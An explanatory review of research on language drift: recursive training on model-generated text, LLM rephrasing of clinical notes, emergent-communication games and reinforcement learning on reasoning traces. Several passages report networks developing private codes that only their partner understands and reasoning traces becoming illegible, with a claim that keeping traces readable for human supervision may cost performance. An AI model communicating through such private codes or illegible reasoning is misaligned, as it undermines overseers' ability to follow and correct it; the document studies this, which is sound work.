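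Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a network that calculates eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. They trained it on 200,000 examples and had it propose 50 answers for each new matrix. At least one answer was accurate to within 1% for 60% of the matrices, but the answer to which the network assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19%. The network's probabilities therefore often failed to identify accurate answers it had already produced. New networks trained on ten million unchecked answers did worse than the original, but selecting the training answers with a perfect check nearly doubled the accuracy.

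Checking final answers also slows the loss of variety. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's outputs repeat each other, rose from 0.32 to 0.64 without a check, but only to about 0.40 when the training data included only solutions with correct answers. However, often 20–40% of those solutions contained an arithmetic error or inconsistency, and the next model learned from them too. A solution that uses a word oddly would also pass this check if its answer were right. The flaws this check misses matter more in reinforcement learning, where a model may train on such solutions many times.

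A model can also judge its own output, although this adds no new information about human usage or correctness. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that filtering by the model's internal confidence can prevent collapse even when all of the training data is generated. Without this filter, errors in their analysis grow exponentially unless there is enough real data. The proof limits error under the paper's conditions, which is a weaker guarantee than staying close to human usage. In practice, the filter also works only if the model is more confident in its good outputs than in its bad ones, and experimental results differ on how often that is true.

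The eigenvalue network failed this test. Self-selection worked better in Feng and colleagues' experiment with news summaries. They trained Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a summary collection, had it summarise all the articles, and kept the summaries it gave the lowest perplexity. Training on these produced a better model than the original. A fine-tuned Llama-3 was better at writing summaries, but using it to select them was hardly better than choosing at random. The researchers think Llama-2 picked examples it could easily learn. They also point out that most of the articles were new to the model, so the training data still included human writing even though the summaries were generated.

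Training a model on its own answers can make its confidence less useful as a filter. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions and learn from its answers, and repeated this five times. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but on the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident, it fell from 87% to 80%. A confidence filter keeps the answers in which the model is most confident. When the researchers kept only the more confident half of the answers in each round, the model's overconfidence got worse, although they ran this test only once.

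Much of the rise in confidence came from two ordinary choices, training on each answer twice and using top-p sampling, which removed some of the less probable tokens. The average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of their spread, fell by 60% over four rounds. In a single run with one pass over each answer and no top-p sampling, the entropy stayed flat. This agrees with theory, since training on exact samples from a model's own distribution produces no change on average.

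Self-judgement can also become too lenient. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), one network both writes responses and judges whether they satisfy a checklist. The two roles share the same biases, so the network can drift towards approving nearly every response, good or bad. Without measures to prevent this, its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps.

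Guo, Wu and Yiu's chains still lost vocabulary even with a larger model as the judge, but other models improve for a while without a judge. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, trained small models on about five million tokens of text they had generated without a prompt. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on several tests of reasoning, mathematics and code, though one early gain on arithmetic word problems mostly faded. The same amount of text from a public corpus did not produce these improvements. LLaMA-3.2-1B improved only on comprehension-style tests and got worse at code.

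Alemohammad and colleagues generated the training text once and used a very low learning rate, so their findings don't contradict the losses seen in long chains. Their results show that a model can improve on benchmarks by training on text with no new human content. In related experiments with Pythia models, benchmark performance held steady or improved while the models' ability to reproduce memorised passages word for word fell by more than 95%. Exact recall is different from ordinary word use, but the result shows how much a model can lose from its human training text without its benchmark scores falling.

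The average probability that a model gives to a text also did not predict whether training on the text would help. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave almost the same average probability to a corpus of its own text and a corpus of LLaMA's, but only its own text improved its reasoning. A filter based on average probability could not have distinguished the two.

### Rewriting human documents

Rewriting starts from content that a person wrote, and developers now use it widely to prepare web text for pretraining. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) reports that earlier studies by Maini, Kang and others found that rephrased text can make pretraining more efficient. They also found that models with fewer than eight billion parameters were good enough to produce it, and that larger ones did not necessarily produce better training data.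 These gains are evidence against a general prediction that generated text makes models worse. But rephrased text can make pretraining more efficient and still contain less slang, fewer unusual constructions and fewer personal styles, so pretraining gains alone don't show that a model's usage stays close to human usage.

In their own experiment, Liu and colleagues had three models with seven or eight billion parameters rephrase 4.6 million notes from hospital records. The models rewrote each note either whole or in chunks of about 150 words. The rewritten notes were shorter than the originals but had longer sentences. They tended to use more general terms and to leave out concepts such as medical devices and particular spaces in the body.

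To test whether rewriting preserved useful information, the researchers trained separate prediction models on the original and rewritten notes. The two worked about equally well for predicting death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a broad billing category. For ICD coding, the model had to choose from about 8,000 detailed diagnosis and procedure codes, and it scored 4–10% lower with rewritten notes than with the originals. Rewriting the notes in chunks closed much of this gap.

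This comparison used rewritten notes for both training and testing. It shows that they contain enough information for the simpler predictions, but not that a model trained on them would work well on clinicians' original notes.

The researchers also used a language model to check individual facts in a small sample. When Llama-3.1 rewrote whole notes of more than 2,000 words, the original supported about 90% of the facts in the new version, but the new version kept only 31% of the original facts. When the notes were rewritten in chunks, the new version kept 79% of the original facts, but the share of supported facts fell to 87%. Each chunk lacks context from the rest of the note, and the models sometimes made up plausible details to replace it.

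One of the researchers read a sample and found that the models' most common error was misunderstanding the clinical context. The models also confused blood pressure values with breathing rates, which changed what the numbers referred to, and made up names and dates that were missing from the originals. A later model could learn to confuse the two measurements if the mistake occurred often enough, but a few isolated mistakes don't amount to semantic drift.

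Rewritten text can also help with rare content when it supplements human text. Liu and colleagues kept all the original training notes for ICD coding, added rewritten notes, and tested the prediction model on human-written notes. The overall score rose only slightly, from 0.564 to 0.570. For 391 codes that each appeared only ten times in the data, it rose from 0.036 to 0.104. That is still low, but the additional wordings evidently gave the model more to learn from.

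Repeated rewriting was less reliable. Over five rounds, a model rephrased its own previous version of each note. Readmission prediction stayed stable, but ICD coding gradually got worse, sometimes by a large margin. This is probably because many descriptions of a seriously ill patient support the same broad prediction, while a diagnosis code may depend on one phrase. Once a rewrite drops that phrase, later rewrites cannot recover it.

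The experiment trained only the prediction models on the new notes and never retrained the rewriting model. It therefore measures how errors accumulate in a set of documents, not how recursive training changes a language model. Retraining the rewriting model on each round's notes could also change how it writes. Developers could avoid some of the accumulated loss by rewriting the original note each time instead of the latest version.

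## Do words change meaning when models are rewarded for succeeding together?

Words can change meaning when models are rewarded for succeeding together, and researchers observed this directly in several experiments between 2017 and 2021. They took networks that had learned from human language and trained them further by having them play games with each other. The networks were tiny by today's standards, but the games made it possible to check what a word referred to, which the experiments on recursive training rarely did.

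### The speaker and the listener

In the simplest game, a speaker sees something the listener can't see and sends a message about it. The listener acts on the message, and both receive a reward if the action was right. Training makes both networks more likely to repeat behaviour that succeeded. The reward depends on the situation and the action, but not on the words.

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses a version with two messages. The speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue". The listener then pushes a red or a blue button. The correct button is red for the triangle and blue for the square.

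Suppose both networks swap the two words. When the speaker sees a triangle, it sends "push blue", and the listener pushes the red button. The pair still succeeds every time, but a person who joins in will always fail.

| Speaker | Listener | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meanings | Ordinary meanings | 100% |
| Swapped meanings | Swapped meanings | 100% |
| Swapped meanings | Human | 0% |
| Human | Swapped meanings | 0% |

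Whether a pair ends up with swapped words depends on where it starts. Let s be the probability that the speaker names the right button in ordinary English, and l the probability that the listener pushes the button named. The pair succeeds if both follow the ordinary meanings or both reverse them, so its chance of success is

s × l + (1 − s) × (1 − l).

Gradual training on this reward changes s at a rate proportional to l − ½, and l at a rate proportional to s − ½. The sum of these rates is proportional to s + l − 1. If that quantity starts negative, it becomes more negative until both probabilities reach zero and the words have completely swapped meanings.

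This can happen even if the listener starts with a fair grasp of English. For example, the listener might start with l = 0.6 and the speaker with s = 0.3, perhaps because the speaker has not yet learned which shape goes with which button. Training could correct the speaker, but changing how the listener responds to the words works just as well. Because the speaker is further from one half, the listener changes faster. By the time l has fallen to 0.5, s has only risen to about 0.33, and from then on both fall to zero. The words have changed meaning because the speaker did not know the task. If s + l starts above 1, the same equations instead lead both networks to the ordinary meanings.

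### From bargaining to translation

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained networks to bargain over books, hats and balls. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people, then bargained with each other for points. Training both negotiators at once made their language drift away from human language, so the researchers kept one fixed after the imitation stage and gave the other a round of training on human dialogues after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

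With these precautions, the negotiator's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues point out that some of this rise may reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English. The negotiator averaged 7.1 points out of 10 against the frozen imitator, which averaged 4.2. Against people, the negotiator averaged 4.3 points to their 5.0, while the imitator averaged 4.7. The negotiator also reached deals with people less often, in 67.3% of dialogues compared with the imitator's 76.5%. Its skill did not transfer well to human partners, but harder bargaining could explain this even if they and the negotiator understood each other.

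Unlike a negotiation, a translation has a single correct message to compare the networks' words with. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had one network translate French picture captions into English and a second translate that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations of talks. They then trained the second network to produce the correct German, and gave the first a higher reward when the second assigned that German a higher probability. The basic reward did not depend on the quality of the English.

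The researchers scored both languages with BLEU, which measures how much a translation's words and phrases overlap with a human version, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table includes two more rewards, explained below.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second network trained | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both networks trained | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with image reward | 14.2 | 26.2 |
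| Both, with language-model reward | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, with both rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Training both networks on the basic reward raised the German score by about 8 points and cut the English score by more than half. About 6 of those points could be gained without changing the English.

The English became repetitive ("table table table"), and at least one word changed meaning. In one model, the first network wrote "punk" where people had written "child", and the second translated it as "Kind", the German for "child". This happened in 15 of the 35 development-set captions whose human English version contained "child". "Punk" never appeared with "child" in the training data, so the networks must have developed this use during the game. This is a convincing case of changed meaning because the odd use recurs and the second network translates it correctly.

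The first remedy was to add a reward for messages to which a separate language model, trained on human English, assigned high probability. Such a reward can't prevent a swap like the one in the button game, since "push red" and "push blue" are equally good English. In the translation game, it restored much of the grammar, but the messages kept less detail, with the share of adjectives from the human versions falling from 32% to 21%. For one caption about an old man in a black jacket, the reward produced a readable sentence that left out "black".

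The second remedy used the photographs that the captions described. A network trained on human captions scored how well each English message matched its photograph, and this score became part of the reward. With the image and language-model rewards combined, the share of adjectives preserved rose to 33%, and of verbs from 18% to 26%. Lee and colleagues still saw some substitutions like "punk" with the language-model reward alone, but none after they added the images.

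The BLEU scores are less clear evidence that images help. Adding images to the language-model reward raised the English score by only one or two points, and images alone barely improved it, partly because BLEU mostly measures surface wording. A language model trained on picture captions brought the English score to about 25 without any image reward, so information about what captions usually contain recovered much of the lost wording. The stronger evidence for images is the preserved content words and the absence of substitutions.

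### Messages that only the partner understands

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested their speakers' messages on people. The speaker and the listener saw the same two clip-art scenes, and the speaker described one so that the listener could pick it out. The table gives listeners' success rates on pairs of similar scenes, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The rates for human listeners come from 400 judgements per speaker.

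| Speaker | Co-trained listener | Human listener |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the game | 98% | 50% |
| Learned only from human captions | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then game reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Chose among ready-made captions | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that never saw human language did best with its partner, but people could only guess at its meaning. Game training also lowered people's success with a speaker that had started from human captions, from 78% to 62%. Penalizing KL divergence from the speaker's original language made this drop smaller. People did best with a speaker whose captioning network was left unchanged. That network wrote 20 candidate captions, and game training affected only the choice among them.

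Lazaridou and colleagues divide language drift into three kinds, including structural and semantic drift. In structural drift, the language stops being grammatical, as in "it is camping camping". They measure this by the probability an ordinary language model assigns to the message. In semantic drift, the message's literal meaning no longer fits the picture. For example, one speaker used "tree" to mean the ground and described a tent as "in the tree". They measure this by the probability a captioning model assigns to the message given the picture, and by the message's overlap with human captions.

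The semantic measures are less specific than the "punk" count. The captioning model also gives very low probabilities to ungrammatical text, so a bad score doesn't necessarily mean that any word has changed what it refers to. The "tree" example is only one message, and it may have been a bad choice by a speaker that was choosing among captions.

Pragmatic drift is a difference between how the speaker's partner interprets a message and how a person would. It can occur even when every sentence is true and fluent. To show this, the researchers had a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. At first, training changed only the part of the speaker that chose the caption, and people scored 92% while the co-trained listener scored 88%. When training also changed how both networks processed the pictures, the listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%.

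In one case, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess which picture was meant, but the co-trained listener picked the right one. The pair might have been using the sentence to mean that Mike had a yellow hat, or even that the picture was darker. This private code is made of ordinary sentences, so checking that the caption is fluent and matches the target picture would not catch it.

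The researchers then replaced the co-trained listener with a fixed one trained on human captions. Success with people rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with the KL penalty, and from 81% to 86% for one that chose among captions. It barely changed for the best speaker and fell from 71% to 68% for another. If these figures also come from about 400 judgements each, the gains are close to what chance could produce. The fixed listener may well help, but these results don't show that it helps reliably.

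### Seeded iterated learning

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent drift by having networks repeatedly learn from slightly drifted copies of themselves.

1. Copy the current pair of networks, called the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the game for 4,000 steps.
3. Have the first teacher translate French captions into English, always choosing the most probable token, and train the first student to imitate these translations for 200 steps.
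4. Freeze the first student and train the second for 300 steps to work with its English.
5. Start again from the updated students.

The brief imitation in the third step is meant to let the student pick up the teacher's regular patterns but not its quirks. The idea comes from iterated learning. Each student continues from a network first trained on human text, so its bias should favour human-like English. After most rounds of imitation, a separate language model did assign higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

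Besides BLEU, Lu and colleagues measured how often an image-matching network could use the English message to pick the right photograph out of 20.

| Training | English | German | Photograph found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9% |
| Ordinary joint training | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7% |
| Joint training with human text mixed in | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7% |

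Ordinary joint training damaged the English about as badly as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiment, although the two groups used different algorithms to train the first network. Seeded iterated learning kept the English at its original score and produced the best German. Mixing in human text kept the English at least as close to the human captions but produced slightly worse German.

When people could see the French original, they preferred the English from seeded iterated learning to that from ordinary joint training in 88% of comparisons. They also preferred it to the English the networks produced before the game, but by a margin that could be due to chance. The method still produced some odd output, such as "a man that the datawall of the datad" for a man in a harness climbing a rock wall.

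The protection lasted only while the method was running. When the researchers stopped it partway and continued with ordinary joint training, the English score soon dropped sharply while the German score kept improving. In a smaller game with 25 artificial words, the word for one property gradually gave way to the word for another under ordinary training.

In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues ran the translation game for longer. After about 150,000 steps, the English of the networks that kept training on human text suddenly collapsed. Giving the human text more weight only delayed this and made the German worse. The human text came from talks, whereas the game used picture captions. Around the time of the collapse, training on the human text and training on the game began to pull the network's weights in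 opposite directions. The researchers suspect that this conflict caused the collapse, but they have shown only that the two coincide.

Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its networks became worse at predicting human translations. Training the teachers on human text as well as the game also avoided the collapse and reduced this decline. A chain of models can therefore produce probable English while losing some of its ability to predict what people write. This would fit the narrowing seen in recursive training.

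### One listener, several tasks

In the button game, a speaker's mistakes can change what the listener does with a word. Jacob and colleagues show that a second task can prevent this. They add a version in which the triangle requires the blue button and the square requires the red one. Each version has its own speaker, but both speakers share one listener. If the speakers start with the same habits, a habit that is wrong in one version is right in the other, so their effects on the listener cancel at first. Each speaker then learns its own task using the listener's existing meanings.

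Jacob and colleagues prove that this eliminates drift as long as the listener starts out better than chance. The proof covers only networks with a single adjustable number each, so they also tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor gives orders in English and an executor controls an army. Both first learned from 5,392 games between people and rule-based opponents. The instructor could choose only from 500 common human orders, so the language could not become ungrammatical, but the executor could still change how it responded to them.

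The researchers trained some pairs on the original game and others on three versions in which the units had different strengths. Then they replaced each executor's own instructor with one that imitated people. The table gives win rates in the original game.

| Training | Own instructor | Human-imitating instructor |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| One version, three times as long | 86.9% | 59.2% |
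| Three versions | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Three versions, three times as long | 90.6% | 67.2% |

The first and third rows are weak evidence on drift. The executor trained on three versions wins about 12 points more often with the human-imitating instructor, but it also wins about 11 points more often with its own, so it may just be better at the game. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison because both executors played the same total number of games. The executor trained on a single version does 10 points better than the other when each plays with its own instructor, but no better when both play with the human-imitating one. So some of its skill depended on its particular partner, although that partner may also have given better orders.

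A more direct test compared the unit named in an order with the unit the executor built. For each type of unit, the researchers calculated the probability of building something else, then added these probabilities together. The total was 2.98 after training on one version of the game and 1.98 after training on three. Some of these errors may date from before the game training, but at least one was useful, because executors tended to build spearmen when told to build swordmen, and spearmen were slightly stronger in the original game. The reward therefore favoured this misreading, whereas in the button game both pairs of meanings work equally well.

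### What holds a word to its meaning

When both networks are learning, the speaker and listener can succeed in these games by agreeing on what words mean, even if people use those words differently. A word's meaning can therefore drift if the reward depends only on the networks' agreement, and it will tend to drift if a new meaning is easier to learn or leads to better actions.

A reference outside the pair removes much of this freedom. The fixed listener had learned from human captions, so a speaker that swapped "red" and "blue" would have lost reward. The photographs imposed the same constraint through a network that had learned which English words go with which pictures. A language model trained on human text is also outside the pair, but it mainly constrains which word sequences are acceptable. The reference has to cover the aspect of meaning that matters, so checking that Mike has a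 hat doesn't prevent the sentence from carrying a private message.

Seeded iterated learning and training on several tasks worked without adding any outside reference during the game. They make the networks less likely to lose the meanings they learned from people. If a network started the game with a word already swapped, neither method would push it to correct the swap.

### Small networks and large models

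The argument about swapped words applies to networks of any size, because it concerns the reward. The rates of drift in these experiments are harder to generalize. Lee and colleagues write that their findings apply generally to language models fine-tuned with this kind of reinforcement learning, but they tested only translators with a single recurrent layer of 256 units. Those networks also translated the captions rather badly before the game began.

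A large model starts with a much better command of common words. In the button game, this would put s + l close to 2 at the start, far from the region where the words swap. Pretraining also ties each word to a huge number of others, and if later training covers many different tasks, a new meaning that helps in one would often cause errors in others. This resembles the protection in Jacob and colleagues' experiments. The protection would be weaker if a developer trained the model for a long time on one narrow task, particularly if the model began with little idea of what to do.

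Some remedies may also work less well at scale. Lazaridou and colleagues expect that choosing among sentences sampled from a general model such as GPT-2 would work poorly, because few of them might suit the task. This was less of a problem for their captioning network, whose sentences were always about the picture it was given.

The same problem could also arise in models that train without a separate partner, as many large models do. A reasoning model writes a trace and then uses it to produce an answer, so it is both speaker and listener, and training changes both roles at once.

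## Does reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks change how a model uses words?

In small experiments, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks made models' reasoning traces harder to follow, mainly when the task was new to the model. There is much less evidence that it changes what words refer to. One widely cited finding of gibberish in reasoning traces depended heavily on which company was running the model.

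### Only the final answer earns reward

RLVR trains a model on its own writing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. In each step, the current model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program rewarded correct attempts, which it identified by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the model's code. The only other reward was for placing the reasoning and the answer between the required tags, so the content of the reasoning was not itself rewarded.

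The training algorithm compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable.

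Reinforcement learning scores each attempt as a whole, so an odd phrase in a correct solution becomes more probable along with the calculation that produced the answer. If the phrase is equally common in correct and wrong attempts, the increases and decreases in its probability cancel on average. But if it appears more often in correct attempts, whether or not it helps the model solve the problem, it becomes more common.

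DeepSeek left the model's reasoning unconstrained and skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The trace still has to contain whatever the model needs to reach its answer. But the reward stays the same if the model starts writing a word with a new meaning and also reads it with that meaning, as when both networks in the button game swapped "red" and "blue".

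### Mixed languages and unreadable traces

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one reasoning trace. When DeepSeek trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language. The company tested this reward on a smaller, seven-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more as training went on, even though it had first learned from the same examples of conversational, human-like reasoning as DeepSeek-R1. The reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores were slightly lower.

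Sullivan and Koller cite this result as evidence that constraining a model's language harms its performance, but the drop was small and occurred on only one of the two benchmarks. They also point out that bilingual people switch languages, so it is unclear how far mixing departs from human language. Each word in a mixed trace can keep its ordinary meaning.

The count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses also rose five- to seven-fold during training, probably partly because the responses became longer. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became much more common after step 8,000. The model still used it to introduce second thoughts, so its meaning had not changed.

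The 2025 study by Jose, which found seemingly nonsensical passages in the traces of reasoning models, is weaker evidence than it first appeared. *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, a post on the online forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, repeated the study's test of DeepSeek-R1 with the same code and the same 100 difficult science questions. In both runs, the model attempted each question three times, and GPT-4o rated how illegible each trace was. The company Targon hosted the model for Jose's run, and another company, Novita, hosted it for the repeat.

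| | Jose's run (Targon) | Repeat (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces rated 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Both companies offered what should have been the same trained model, so training can't explain the difference. The most likely cause is a fault in Targon's setup, but nostalgebraist had no official version to compare with because DeepSeek no longer offered the model. In a reply to the post, Jose accepted that bad setups had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

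Jose still finds it interesting that models seemed to get some use out of the illegible passages. But in the original run, 42 of the 60 least legible traces ended in a wrong answer. Jose points out that an illegible passage could help a model and still be worse than the readable reasoning the model might have written instead.

There are also reports of illegible traces from other models. Sullivan and Koller reproduce an excerpt from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which fragments such as "Ear illusions" appear next to an ordinary remark about code. Such excerpts show that illegible text occurs, but not how common it is or whether it helps the model.

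### Odd prose in finished answers

Users have also complained about the style of the text models write for them to read. People call one such style "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator for this style, says in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* that expressions like "gated on" and "load-bearing" already existed in technical fields. The models are distinctive in how often they use these expressions and how densely they pack them together. This would be drift in frequency and style, since an engineer could recognise the individual terms.

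Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, measured several features known to slow readers down. They found that the most advanced models overuse rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns (such as "to gate"), inanimate subjects, and clauses like "the report the editor rejected", compared with paraphrases. The effects were smaller overall for a set of essays, and models differed notably.

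The overuse of rare word sequences is the opposite of what happens in recursive training, where they tend to disappear first, so the two kinds of self-training can move a model's language in different directions. According to *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026), the researchers think training for mathematics, code and reasoning favours dense information over successful communication. That is plausible, but counting constructions in finished text can't identify which stage of training produced them.

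IT之家's *Anthropic 工程师解释为何 Claude 写作变差*, a Chinese news report from September 2026, gives a more specific explanation from an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude. According to the engineer, later Claude models were trained more on mathematics and code, and were also trained heavily to write technical explanations for other models. They learned to write for readers that can keep track of far more detail than a person can. The engineer said more training on mathematics and code has to be balanced by more reward for explanations that people find easy to read.

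If this account is right, the training rewarded the explanations themselves for how well a model could understand them, so the lack of reward for the trace is not the main cause of Claudish. That training is closer to the picture games, in which a speaker's partner understood messages that people did not. The account comes from an insider, but it reached the public second-hand and without measurements.

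Developers can change at least the surface of this style between releases. Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente* cites figures from Arena, a platform that compares chatbots, showing that em dashes fell from 15.2 per 1,000 words in Claude Opus 5 to 0.8 in Opus 5.5. Average sentence length fell from 12.1 to 10.0 words, while the average response grew from 453 to 481 words. These figures cover only punctuation and length, so we can't tell from them whether the models' word choice became more human.

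### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller's October 2026 preprint is the most direct attempt to establish whether RLVR causes language drift. For a model π that writes a trace z and an answer y in response to a prompt x, the KL divergence they use to measure drift is

LD(π) = E[KL(P_human(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x))],

where E is the average over the prompts that people give. The theorems assume that every possible text has some probability and that texts have a maximum length.

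Theorem 1 is that RLVR permits unlimited drift. From any starting model, a sequence of models can drift past any limit without expected reward ever falling below its starting value. To prove this, Sullivan and Koller choose for each prompt the trace that people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer, which keeps the reward from falling. They then shift probability onto this trace-answer pair, so that after n steps every other pair has 1/(n + 1) of its original probability. The KL divergence has then risen by about ln(n + 1), which has no upper limit.

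The theorem shows that the reward allows drift, but Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR doesn't by itself cause it. The proof doesn't show that such a sequence is likely. A real algorithm can reward only what the model writes, and a model would almost never write the trace in the proof. The proof also lets the model give the right answer after pure nonsense. A model that needs its trace to do a calculation has less freedom, although it could still do the calculation in a private notation.

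By Theorem 2, there is an upper limit on how far supervised fine-tuning can move a model from the human distribution. The model learns to match the distribution behind the dataset, and the KL divergence from the human distribution to the dataset's distribution is fixed and finite. If the training loss on the dataset's distribution never rises, the model can't move infinitely far from that distribution, so it can't move infinitely far from the human one either.

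The bound in the proof is finite but can be very large, because it grows with the largest ratio between the probability that people write a text and the text's probability under the dataset's distribution. If people write some solution with a probability of one in a thousand and the dataset's distribution gives it one in a billion, the bound is at least about a million. By comparison, the drift in the "bank" example from low-temperature sampling was 0.31 after ten generations.

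The bound also assumes a single fixed dataset, so it doesn't limit drift across rounds when the previous model generates new data for each one. In the "bank" example, each model satisfies the theorem within its own round, but the next round has a different distribution and therefore a different bound. The KL divergence from human usage reaches about 1.5 after twenty rounds and 4.9 after thirty, and it keeps growing. Supervised fine-tuning limits drift only if its target stays fixed, for example because human text remains in the data.

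Theorem 3 is that for every limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the best answer, so it gives zero probability to every other answer. Because people sometimes give those other answers, the KL divergence is infinite.

This divergence can come from the answers alone. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the traces that people write but gets the answer right more often. Its drift is then 0.144 if it is right 99% of the time and 0.37 if it is right 99.9% of the time, as in the sofa and settee example. Each further tenfold cut in errors adds about 0.23. A model could therefore come very close to the maximum reward with modest drift and no change in its reasoning.

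Sullivan and Koller reply that this would still be language drift. They argue that human-like traces lead to wrong answers on a task that people usually fail, so a model that wrote such a trace and then gave the correct answer would have to be interpreting the trace in a new way. This is a fair point about models that keep human-like traces, but a model could also find a correct argument that few people would think of and write it in plain English. Under the definition, this would be drift because people rarely write that argument, even though every word has its ordinary meaning.

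Sullivan and Koller infer from Theorem 3 that keeping traces readable enough for people to supervise a model's reasoning may reduce the model's performance. The theorem doesn't establish by how much, and they have not yet tested this inference experimentally.

### An experiment with small models

Sullivan and Koller used three small base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. They trained separate copies of each model on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems with written solutions, using RLVR for some and supervised fine-tuning on the written solutions for others. They ran each method with five random seeds per model, for 30 runs in total.

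The base models often answered a problem and then invented another. The researchers graded the last answer, so a model could earn more reward just by stopping after the first problem. They therefore also checked how often the first of several answers was correct.

| Model | Untrained, first answer | Untrained, last answer | After RLVR | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
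| Gemma | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

The first two columns don't overlap, so adding them shows that the untrained Qwen model had a correct answer in the right place about 61% of the time. Learning to stop would account for about two thirds of its improvement under RLVR. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more.

To measure legibility, the researchers cut off each trace at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three other small models then guessed the final answer from the partial trace, without seeing the problem. A guess counted as successful if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

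In a variant of the test, the readers were models of the same type, trained the same way but with different seeds. The next table shows the difference in legibility between RLVR and fine-tuning, measured as the area under a curve across the cut-off points. Negative values mean that the RLVR traces were less legible. "Matched" rows compare models with similar accuracy.

| Readers | Models compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
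|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three other models | Best | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| | Matched | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Runs with other seeds | Best | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| | Matched | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

The results fit Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis that a model drifts when it has to discover new behaviour to solve a task. RLVR made traces less legible for Llama and Gemma, but not for Qwen, which could already do much of the task. Differences in accuracy are unlikely to explain the result, given the matched rows.

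The size of the effect is hard to judge. A difference of −0.24 means that readers matched the answer less often, by an average of just under 3 percentage points if the areas treat neighbouring cut-off points as one unit apart, or about 27 points if they treat them as a tenth apart. The smaller figure is more likely. On the other scale, Qwen's +0.56 would require a very large average difference, which is implausible because readers can hardly guess an answer from the first half of a trace.

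Legibility scores in this test also depend on more than whether the language is ordinary. A trace that leaves its main calculation to the end would score badly even if every sentence were plain. The fine-tuned models had learned to imitate GSM8K's own solutions, and the reader models had probably seen similar solutions in training, which would make those traces easier to predict. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the reader models have themselves drifted from human language, but argue that three models are unlikely to have drifted in the same way. Models with similar training could still share some biases, and the test had no human readers.

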